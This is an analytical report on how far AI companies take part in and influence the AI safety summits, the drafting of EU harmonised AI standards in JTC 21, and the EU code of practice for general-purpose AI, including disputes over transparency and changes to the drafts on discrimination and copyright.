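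Industry makes up a third of the organisations on this list. The share changes a little with the definition of industry, as KBPO's figure does. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) classed only 34 of the 40 industry bodies as technology companies; the other six included trade bodies such as techUK. A broader definition would add organisations that Britain listed under academia and civil society, such as Cohere for AI, which was the research arm of the company Cohere; the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded; and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which develops its own models and signed the company commitments in Seoul.

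| What is counted | Industry | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies, as UKTN classed them | 34 | 120 | 28% |
| All bodies listed as industry | 40 | 120 | 33% |
| The same, plus the three industry-linked bodies | 43 | 120 | 36% |
| Participants named in the leaders' session on testing | 10 | 21 | 48% |

These percentages are not comparable with KBPO's, because KBPO counts people and the British list names only organisations. If every organisation had sent one person, industry would also have made up a third of the people. Its share would have been 23% if each government had sent three people and everyone else one, or half if each company had sent two and everyone else one.

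The total attendance is also uncertain. Alanoca and Okolo put it at 100, in line with Clifford's plan, but the list has more than 100 organisations. Either some organisations sent nobody or the figure leaves some people out.

The list also doesn't show whether any government brought company staff on its delegation, because it gives only the country's name. KBPO can identify such people at a COP because the UNFCCC's list gives names and affiliations. A proper count for Bletchley would need the same information, along with a record of who attended. The UK government also published a participant list for Seoul, but it too names only governments and organisations, so a count based on it would have the same problem.

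The last row of the table is probably the most informative. Industry made up a third of the organisations at the summit, but almost half of the participants named in a session with heads of government. Academic and civil society organisations made up 38% of those at the summit, and none were named in the session. The statement counts Google and Google DeepMind separately, although they belong to the same group. Counting them as one would lower industry's share of the session only to 45%.

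Counting attendees across a whole summit is even less useful when anyone can attend. If AI companies had sent 10,000 people to New Delhi, they would have made up less than 2% of the 600,000 recorded participants, and their chief executives would still have had their own roundtable. Measuring companies' share of speakers or sessions partly avoids this problem. Alanoca and Okolo report that technology companies supplied almost half of the speakers at the 2025 AI for Good summit, a separate event that the ITU holds in Geneva. But those shares measure visibility, and a company may care more about a private meeting with a minister than about a panel.

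### Whether companies should be there

The main reason to invite AI companies is that they control access to their models. Governments that want to test a model before its release need the developer's cooperation unless they have legal powers to demand access. Companies also have to sign the voluntary commitments they will carry out, whereas governments can adopt COP decisions without oil companies' signatures.

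The Bletchley summit gives this argument some support. The UK government presented the testing agreement as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging the safety of their own models. If so, the companies attended a meeting that slightly reduced their own freedom. Tennison, a critic of the technology companies, now believes that Bletchley came closer than any other summit to securing concrete government commitments with tangible requirements for industry, and to bringing AI's advocates face to face with its critics.

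Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024, almost six months later, that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. It was still early, and the delay did not mean they had refused. But a company that is slow to honour a voluntary pledge faces no penalty, and it has already had the publicity of appearing beside a prime minister. Hickok and colleagues add that the summit series has no way of tracking progress on commitments from one summit to the next. A session in Seoul partly filled this gap, although it relied on companies to report their own progress on the Bletchley commitments.

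Critics also worry about who is treated as an expert. Civil society groups that took part in the Bletchley roundtables warned afterwards that relying mainly on a narrow section of the industry would concentrate power further and produce rules unfit for purpose. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was listed as a Bletchley participant, but by 2026 it was asking whether groups like itself should attend the summits at all. Its *Reframing Impact* criticises opaque organisation, participation that is often a formality, and an agenda that shifts to suit individual states and companies. It suggests that campaigners might achieve more in their own countries, where they can contest national laws and local data centres.

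The need for companies' signatures justifies less access than the hosts have granted. It is a good reason to have developers present when governments ask for a pledge, a weaker reason to give chief executives a private roundtable, and no reason to keep other people out. The argument is also weaker wherever a law applies, since the EU's AI Act binds providers whether or not they have promised anything at a summit. Hosts can also invite both companies and their critics. Both attended the Bletchley roundtables, which evidently did not deter companies, since sixteen signed the commitments in Seoul half a year later.

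## AI companies in the bodies that write technical standards

A company that wants to help write a European AI standard can join the standards body of any country where it has an office, pay the membership fee and ask to take part in the drafting. It does not need a government's invitation, as it would for an AI summit. Standards carry more legal weight than a summit declaration, yet the public knows far less about who writes them than about who attends a COP.

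### The path of one standard

The first standard written for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its high-risk AI systems in line with the law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a suite of standards and not specific to any sector. The standard took almost three and a half years to go from the Commission's request to legal effect.

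The European Commission starts the process by asking CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular articles of the AI Act. It did so in May 2023, before the Act was law, and issued an amended request in 2025. Companies have no formal part in writing a request, although the Commission consults four EU-funded groups that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. The Commission described its role in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions.

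Work on EN 18286 began with an argument about whether Europe needed a new standard. The global standards bodies ISO and IEC already had one for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an expert who sat on both the global committee and the European one, JTC 21. The expert described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the existing standard. The investigation also reports that the Microsoft employee who had edited 42001 was the JTC 21 editor for the European project.

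The Commission ruled 42001 unsuitable because the global standard treats risk as a threat to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The experts then went through it line by line and kept what fitted. If companies did push hard for the standard, they lost on the main point, but Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute delayed the work by over a year. Some of its interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays, which is plausible but unproven.

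Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. Each body runs a "mirror committee" that follows the European work and agrees the country's position. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a multinational can join the mirror committee in every country where it has a branch. Other interviewees said large companies also pay consultants to represent them in countries where they have no office.

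One of JTC 21's five working groups, on "operational aspects", drafted EN 18286. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the group, so big companies do not run every part of the committee. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded scheme that pays experts to take part, names a German expert as convenor for the standard on its page *Artificial intelligence*.

In a working group, experts speak for themselves and their employers rather than for a country. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company with an internal policy on the subject can submit it and so shape the draft that everyone else works from. This is probably an employee's best chance to influence the standard, because the later steps mostly amend, accept or reject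 existing wording.

Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law to the experts but do not draft standards or vote on them. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements.

CEN sent the draft to its national members for public enquiry in October 2025, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Anyone may comment at this stage through a national body. The German body took comments until 20 April 2026 and sold copies of the draft from €149.80, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The stage record in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the formal vote closed with approval on 11 June, which left little time to act on late German comments.

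The national bodies cast the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position that the mirror committee has agreed, but the head still has some leeway, as one expert explained: "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

The Commission then checks the standard against the law. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which outside consultants scrutinise an annex that matches the standard's requirements to provisions of the law. For AI, the Commission chose to rely on its own staff. Ernst & Young, which had assessed earlier standards, works for several technology companies and has people in JTC 21. The Commission confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI standards.

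According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can still object formally, in which case the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

| Step | Date for EN 18286 | What a company employee can do |
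|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | May 2023, amended 2025 | No formal role |
| Appointment of experts | Ongoing | Join through any country where the company has an office |
| Drafting in the working group | Until October 2025 | Propose wording, edit the draft, oppose other people's wording |
| Public enquiry | From October 2025 | Comment through a national body and help settle its position |
| Formal vote | Closed 11 June 2026 | Argue in the mirror committee; head a national delegation |
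| Commission review and publication | In effect 14 October 2026 | No formal role |

Other standards are further behind. The draft standard on risk management, arguably the most important, went to public enquiry only in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). Regulation 2026/1744 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) cites the late standards as one reason why complying with the AI Act had become more burdensome than expected, and calls for measures to make it easier. Companies that want lighter rules may therefore benefit from late standards even if nobody delayed them on purpose.

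### Who sits in JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory published the best-known count in January 2025. It identified 143 people who said they were involved in JTC 21 or whom others described as involved. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks and 13 (9%) from civil society. The other 29 belonged to none of these groups.

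The European Commission largely accepted the finding in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). It said that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that civil society had more experts in this area than in other areas of product safety.

A year later, by contrast, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. It cited the results of a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent the experts in March 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation chairs the task group, so there is no obvious reason to suspect that the questionnaire was biased towards industry.

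Both findings could be correct, because they may differ only in how they class consultants. Corporations alone account for 38% of the 143 people in the campaigners' sample. Counting the 24 consultants as independents would put the share outside corporations at 62%, which would support the Commission's claim. The Commission's reply does not define "independents", but self-employed consultants could easily describe themselves that way.

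Consultants can't be satisfactorily classed as either industry or independent, because a consultant's clients may include a technology company, a hospital, or nobody with an interest in the standard. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that only a speaker's name and country come up in JTC 21 meetings. Either classification therefore involves guessing about their clients, though classing them all as independent gives them more benefit of the doubt.

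The two methods have other weaknesses. The campaigners mostly searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people others mentioned and a few from conference profiles and similar pages. They could not confirm every membership, though several sources told them the list looked accurate. They saw no reason to assume that some kinds of expert report their membership more than others. That seems too confident, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has much more reason to advertise a seat on the committee than a civil servant does.

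The sample also leaves out a large part of the committee. The Commission said in January 2025 that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, the campaigners missed 57 of them, and the share from corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 57 belonged to either, to 68%, if all of them did. *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives a figure of over 1,000 experts, but that includes the national bodies, so the size of JTC 21 itself remains unclear.

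A questionnaire could do better, since it can reach every registered expert, but the European Commission did not give the number of replies or the response rate. The full results are on an online platform that only members and a few officials can open. Experts who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer a task group on inclusiveness, which would inflate civil society's share. The membership itself may also have changed, because the Commission had been paying for more outside experts to join.

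The campaigners' head count does not support their stronger claim that Big Tech dominates the committee. They found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, for a total of at least 15 people, or about 10% of the sample. More than half of the corporate representatives were European, and most European companies had only one representative each.

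The case that companies dominate standards bodies depends on interviews about what happens in meetings. One expert had seen people from seven countries raise their hands in apparent agreement, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". An officer active in a national AI committee said that about twenty people there keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. If so, a company with two hard-working employees may have more influence than ten organisations that merely registered. A consumer group could gain influence in the same way, and the few civil society experts told the campaigners that their own active participation was making a difference.

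Some national standards bodies publish the members of their mirror committees, which decide how their countries vote. These lists are firmer evidence than LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French committee and civil society 4%. On the British committee, which takes part despite Brexit, over half of the 89 members came from industry and two from civil society. Industry held 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch committee. Figures from three countries cannot be generalized to all of Europe.

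### Why public records cannot settle the dispute

Even JTC 21's members have no official list of the experts' employers. The European Commission says that the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. A Google engineer appointed by Germany's DIN therefore appears only as an expert from DIN. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for documents showing the experts' affiliations, and the Commission replied in August that it held none.

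This also casts some doubt on the Commission's statement in January 2025 that industry was in the majority. The Commission said then that it had access to the list of all registered members, but the list leaves out their employers, so it can't have worked out the majority from that. It also said it had no official figures. Its concession was probably an impression, though an informed one, given how many meetings its officials attend.

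The code of conduct makes it harder for insiders to disclose who takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a rule against revealing "the identity nor the affiliation of other participants", but the fuller wording in the European Commission's reply is narrower than this excerpt suggests. The rule applies when someone uses information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, and it does not apply if the other person consents. Experts can still name themselves, as many do on LinkedIn.

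In practice, people seem to read the rule broadly. A member of a non-profit organisation told the campaigners, "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee." Under a separate rule, working documents should not leave the bodies that cooperate in the work. The minutes are available only to members. JTC 21 has a public website and an inclusiveness newsletter, and in 2024 its chair published an overview of the standards in progress, which he described as highly unusual for such a committee. Outsiders can learn a fair amount from these sources about what the committee is working on, but they cannot find out who is doing the work.

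### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice gave the campaigners grounds to challenge this secrecy. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law even though private bodies write them, and that the Commission must subject the work to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing such standards.

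The second ruling threatens the standards bodies' income, which comes partly from selling standards. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports that ISO and IEC responded with their own court case.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, release the minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It cited the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on new laws, as a model.

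The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect documents, including a list of members with their affiliations. She was particularly interested in the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produced them. She thought this statement was hard to reconcile with the case law.

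In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission conceded that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, and described its observers, interim review and final check. It also cited the reports that CEN and CENELEC must send it every six months, which must cover how well the two bodies represent different interests. But it maintained that the technical content was the responsibility of the standards bodies.

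The Commission made no concessions on secrecy. It argued that the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling covers neither drafts nor minutes, because a standard produces legal effects only once the Official Journal has cited it. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The argument about drafts is a reasonable reading of the ruling, but it means the public gains a right to see the text only when it is largely too late to change it. People can comment during the public enquiry, but by then the experts have already written the draft.

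The Commission also rejected applying the rules for expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and under the same rule no company that provides AI systems could send anyone to JTC 21. That is a fair reason not to adopt all of the rules, but it is a weak argument against publishing affiliations, since experts can name their employers and keep their seats. On publication, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

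Anjinho wrote to the Commission again on 30 April 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitored the work and how it encouraged wider participation. On transparency, she noted that the Court had ruled on finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

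The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she was satisfied that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and she made a series of suggestions.

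The European Ombudsman's office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The campaigners won only in part. Anjinho cleared the Commission of wrongdoing, and an Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind it. The inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, not that of CEN and CENELEC, so the finding does not show that the membership of JTC 21 is balanced. The main benefit to the campaigners is that an independent official now agrees that the process should be more open.

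### The global committee and the American consortium

European AI standards often begin as international ones. ISO and IEC have a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, which has been writing standards since 2018, and JTC 21 can adopt them directly. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Seven of the ISO/IEC standards had a named editor, and six of those editors represented companies. A company that influences a text in SC 42 may therefore have less need to influence the European version.

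Industry may be even more prominent in SC 42 than in JTC 21, but the evidence is limited. A vice-president of Huawei's research arm chairs SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA convene some of its working groups. People who had sat on both committees told the campaigners that almost everyone at the global level came from Big Tech. The only figures the campaigners could cite come from a 2004 study of ISO as a whole, in which industry and consultants together made up half of the participants, slightly less than the 55% the campaigners found in JTC 21. It is harder for civil society groups to take part at the global level, because those with a guaranteed place in the European process do not automatically get one at ISO and IEC.

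The United States has been more open about membership in at least one case. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, launched a consortium on AI safety in February 2024, it published the names of more than 200 member organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Less depended on their work, because NIST's guidance is voluntary and following it does not create a presumption of conformity with a law. Like Britain's list for Bletchley, the American list named organisations but not individuals, so it did not show who wrote the guidance.

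## AI companies in the drafting of the EU code of practice

Anyone can compare the successive drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI with what companies asked for, which is much harder for a standard written in JTC 21. Lawmakers added rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations over the AI Act and left them fairly vague. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, formal standard-setting did not suit the Act's short timetable, so lawmakers provided for a code to fill in the details.

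### Three drafts and a final text

Under Article 56(3) of the AI Act, the AI Office "may invite" all providers of general-purpose models, along with national authorities, "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code. Civil society organisations, academics, other companies and independent experts "may support the process". *Regulating AI Agents* interprets this as a leading role for providers and a supporting one for everyone else. That is a fair reading, but the article does not specify who writes the code. The Commission chose independent experts to write it, though the Act mentions them only among the supporters.

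The European AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts in September 2024 to chair and vice-chair four working groups. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one group on transparency and copyright and another on assessing systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The other two groups dealt with technical and organisational measures to reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

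Some 1,000 participants could give feedback on the code, according to Kroet's Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Corporate Europe Observatory, which also investigated JTC 21, investigated the code with the German group LobbyControl. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, published on 30 April 2025, says that over 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest and nearly 400 organisations were approved. The counts of 1,000 participants and 400 organisations could both be right if many organisations sent several people.

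The experts presented their first draft on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Participants in the copyright group had until noon on 15 January to comment on the second draft through a survey, a period that included Christmas and New Year. *WG 1* (2025), the response from COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, includes the survey form. The third draft arrived in March, nearly a month late and without warning, and participants had until 30 March to respond.

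The Commission planned to present the final code at a plenary in May, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. It missed the Act's 2 May deadline and published the code on 10 July 2025. The chairs released no further drafts between March and July, so it is harder to connect changes made in that period to anyone's comments.

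### Who could reach the chairs

Companies that develop general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that nearly half of the companies invited were from the US. These 15 companies included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some European developers, such as France's Mistral AI, were also invited. The other 350 or so organisations, including European companies, small firms and campaigners, could attend working groups and plenaries but not these workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said these organisations never received the workshop minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

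Working group participants had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions, although some sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or post comments during a meeting. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends free expression, said they could react to speakers only with emojis. Voting is a reasonable way to ration time in a meeting with hundreds of people, but it gives participants no chance to challenge an answer.

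The AI Office also did not give participants a full list of who was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council, which represents authors' organisations, wrote down names as they appeared on the screen and looked them up later to find possible allies. Participants sometimes had to request a slot to speak about a document before they had seen it. The council complained in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) that the process had systematically pushed creators and civil society aside.

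Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own but got one only after the third draft. Van der Geest says the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Some other groups stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, although one representative worried that their presence would legitimise it.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied unequal treatment, telling Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels. The second claim is hard to accept, since the Commission's own announcement of the second draft mentions provider workshops separately from the working groups. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain more persuasively suggested that the arrangement might be a compromise: the Commission included civil society, though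 the Act did not require it, and gave providers direct access in return. This might justify separate workshops, but it does not explain why nobody else saw the minutes.

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Providers were outnumbered, making up just over 30 of nearly 400 organisations (about 8%), but they had the best access to the people writing the text. In its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, sent to Germany's finance ministry, Google described the working groups as "led by members of civil society", although their leaders were independent experts whom the Commission had appointed.

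Ten days before the code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious accusation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that a few leading US companies had been given bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. If so, only those companies could object to the new wording while it could still change. Nemitz had been a director at the Commission and Oueslati worked on the AI Act at The Future Society, a think tank, so both were well placed to hear about such an arrangement. But their article does not name the companies or give a source. The accusation is plausible, but the article is its only known source. *Regulating AI Agents* repeats the concern but cites the same article, and Oueslati co-wrote both.

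Chatham House, a London policy institute, called the drafting process transparent and inclusive in *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) and recommended that other governments learn from it. "Inclusive" seems fair, since hundreds of organisations could comment on three drafts, but "transparent" describes only the drafts and not the provider workshops. Chatham House also suggested that the AI Office help produce a public report on the process, covering which meetings should be open or closed and how to deal with lobbying by powerful companies.

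### Large-scale discrimination

The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, according to *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. A biased general-purpose model could spread discrimination widely, because many employers or welfare offices might build on it.

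The second draft kept discrimination on the list but added a weaker category of risks that providers only had to consider. Google and Microsoft then asked for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved to the weaker category. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained both companies' lobby papers, found identical wording in them and concluded that the two competitors had coordinated their positions in detail.

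Google and Microsoft very probably coordinated, but the matching wording in their papers can be explained by a joint response to the second draft that several providers endorsed. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* contains phrases on copyright that campaigners quote from the two companies' papers. Google's German subsidiary sent it to Germany's digital ministry on 25 February 2025, before the third draft appeared, according to an entry in Germany's public lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung*, 2025). Competitors often lobby together, so the matching text is better evidence of a shared position than of anything improper.

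In the joint paper, the companies argued that discrimination is not specific to a model's most advanced capabilities. They wrote that it depends heavily on how someone deploys the model, so it is especially difficult to measure in the model itself. This is a reasonable technical point, since a model might treat job applicants unfairly in a recruitment system but cause no such problem in a coding tool.

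The companies also pointed out that the chairs had already suggested removing discrimination from the list, in an open question on the feedback form for the second draft. This weakens the claim that the companies caused the change, since the chairs may have been leaning towards it before they read the joint paper. But the companies could have prompted that question with their concerns about the first draft, which they thanked the chairs for considering in the same paper.

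The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination to a list of other risks "for potential consideration". Providers would have to examine it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Van der Geest objected that the providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

The final code did not put discrimination back on its main list of systemic risks, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories with the most capable models must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, criticised the final text for tightening this open-ended duty to identify risks. Critics of the third draft got back part of what they had lost, because providers must now consider fundamental rights.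 But each provider still makes the first judgement on whether discrimination by its model amounts to a systemic risk.

### Copyright checks on third-party data

AI companies collect some of their training data with web crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, and also use datasets that others have compiled. The drafters had to decide how far a company should check whether those datasets comply with copyright law.

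Under the first draft, signatories were to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before contracting with a third party for the use of datasets (quoted in COMMUNIA, 2024). The second draft went somewhat further. According to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, signatories would make reasonable efforts to assess whether third-party datasets complied with copyright law. For private datasets, they would also try to obtain assurances from the suppliers.

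Rightsholders already thought the second draft was too weak. In one of the *Joint letters* collected by a European magazine publishers' association, they complained that it might require developers to make only "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access to protected works. They believed EU law required lawful access itself.

The companies wanted the measure on third-party data removed. They argued in the joint paper that the measure reversed the burden of proof, because a developer would have to show that it had respected copyright before anyone had accused it of infringement. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German register, makes the same argument and request. Google asked for less in its summary for the finance ministry, proposing to limit due diligence to "reasonable efforts".

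The argument about the burden of proof seems overstated, since making reasonable enquiries about a dataset requires much less than proving in court that every work in it is lawful. The companies had a better practical objection, which was that a publicly available dataset may come with little information about its origins and there may be nobody to ask for assurances.

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) kept a check on data from suppliers but made it much narrower. Signatories would make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that gathered the data had obeyed robots.txt, a file listing the pages of a website that crawlers should leave alone. Looking at the supplier's website or sending a request could be enough, and signatories would not have to verify the answer or assess individual works.

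The third draft no longer required a company to assess whether a dataset complied with copyright law, only whether a crawler had followed instructions. This was more important than the change Corporate Europe Observatory describes, from due diligence to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", because the second draft had also required only reasonable efforts. A dataset of pirated books could pass the new check if the pirate site's robots.txt file allowed crawlers in. Open Future, a group that works on digital policy, warned that the third draft would leave downloading pirated books outside the code.

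The final copyright chapter omits the measure on third-party data that providers had asked to have deleted. It covers a company's copyright policy, its own crawling, opt-outs by rightsholders, infringing output and complaints. Ordinary copyright law still applies to the datasets providers use.

| Stage | Large-scale discrimination | Checks on third-party data |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the list of systemic risks | Reasonable due diligence before a contract |
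| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on the list, but with a new optional category below it | Reasonable efforts to assess compliance, plus assurances for private datasets |
| Companies' joint paper, February 2025 | Remove it from the list | Delete the measure |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional, with conditions | Reasonable efforts to learn whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt |
| Final code, July 2025 | Off the main list, but signatories must look for other risks to fundamental rights | No measure |

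Other requests in the joint paper had mixed results. The companies wanted a narrower commitment not to crawl piracy sites, and the third draft limited it to sites that courts or public authorities in Europe had recognised as such. They also wanted to drop a commitment to honour opt-outs expressed in ways other than robots.txt, or at least to replace "best efforts" with "reasonable efforts". The third draft kept both the commitment and the words "best efforts". It also kept a contact point for copyright complaints, although the companies had questioned its value.

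The third draft also weakened the provisions for informing rightsholders. COMMUNIA (2025) thought the second draft had met at least some of their legitimate need for information, and that the third met less of it. A company would only have to take "reasonable measures" to let rightsholders find out how its crawlers handled opt-outs, and the draft encouraged but did not require it to publish a summary of its copyright policy.

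The evidence that the companies' requests caused the changes is somewhat stronger for third-party data than for discrimination, because nothing in the joint paper suggests that the chairs had already proposed deleting the third-party data measure.

### Whether the drafts went beyond the Act

The companies' main legal argument was that the drafters were creating duties that were not in the AI Act. Google told the finance ministry that the code revived ideas that lawmakers had "debated and rejected". In the joint paper, the companies made this argument against mandatory outside assessments of their models and against responsibility for what customers do with those models. They also objected that the copyright section would let the AI Office interpret copyright law, which they considered a job for the courts.

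The companies said that giving outside evaluators access to a model's internal workings was a "red line", mainly because of the risks to security and intellectual property. They instead offered access through an API, which lets evaluators send a model inputs and see its outputs but not inspect it. The dispute was about safety practice as well as the scope of the law.

The Act gives some support to both sides on discrimination. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which helps the companies. But the same definition covers foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. The drafters could reasonably have kept discrimination on the list or taken it off.

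The Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It specifically mentions opt-outs but not checks on other people's datasets, so the companies could fairly call those checks an addition. But it makes little sense for a policy on complying with copyright law to ignore a large source of training data.

Concern about the limits of the Act extended beyond companies. In 2024, COMMUNIA, which wants more disclosure of training data than the companies do, objected to a different part of the first draft. That part would have required providers to pass on to their customers a duty to prevent output that closely resembled protected works. COMMUNIA argued that this requirement had no legal basis and could restrict legitimate uses such as parody and quotation.

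Some of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act thought the drafts departed from it in the opposite direction. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that in March a group of members of the European Parliament, including the Act's rapporteur Brando Benifei, wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen to express "grave concern" that the drafts were watering down the Act. Their view of what lawmakers intended deserves some weight, but they spoke only for themselves, and the Act was also a compromise with the member states.

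Signing the code was voluntary. This limited the practical force of the companies' complaint that the code exceeded the law, but it also gave them a strong position in the negotiations, because they could refuse to sign.

### The threat not to sign

A code that most of the leading AI companies refused to sign would have embarrassed the Commission. One civil society representative told the campaigners that such a code would be "a joke" and that the Commission therefore wanted to give companies just enough to make them sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU had begun to judge the code by whether Big Tech signed it, and that this let companies use refusal to weaken it.

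According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign the code, five months before the final version was available. Corporate Europe Observatory instead reports that Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. If the refusal was conditional, Meta was offering to bargain, whereas an outright refusal would have given the drafters no reason to make concessions.

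Google also cast doubt on its participation. About a week after the two companies criticised the code, Virkkunen promised at the Paris AI summit that the code would not create "any extra burden". The timing suggests that the Commission felt the pressure, though the promise also fit its wider campaign to simplify EU rules.

Nemitz and Oueslati think the Commission had more bargaining power than it realised. It could give the code general validity in the EU without the companies' signatures, and possibly in a stricter version. A company that refused to sign would also have to prove its compliance by other means, though this burden was less visible than the political damage a refusal would do to the Commission.

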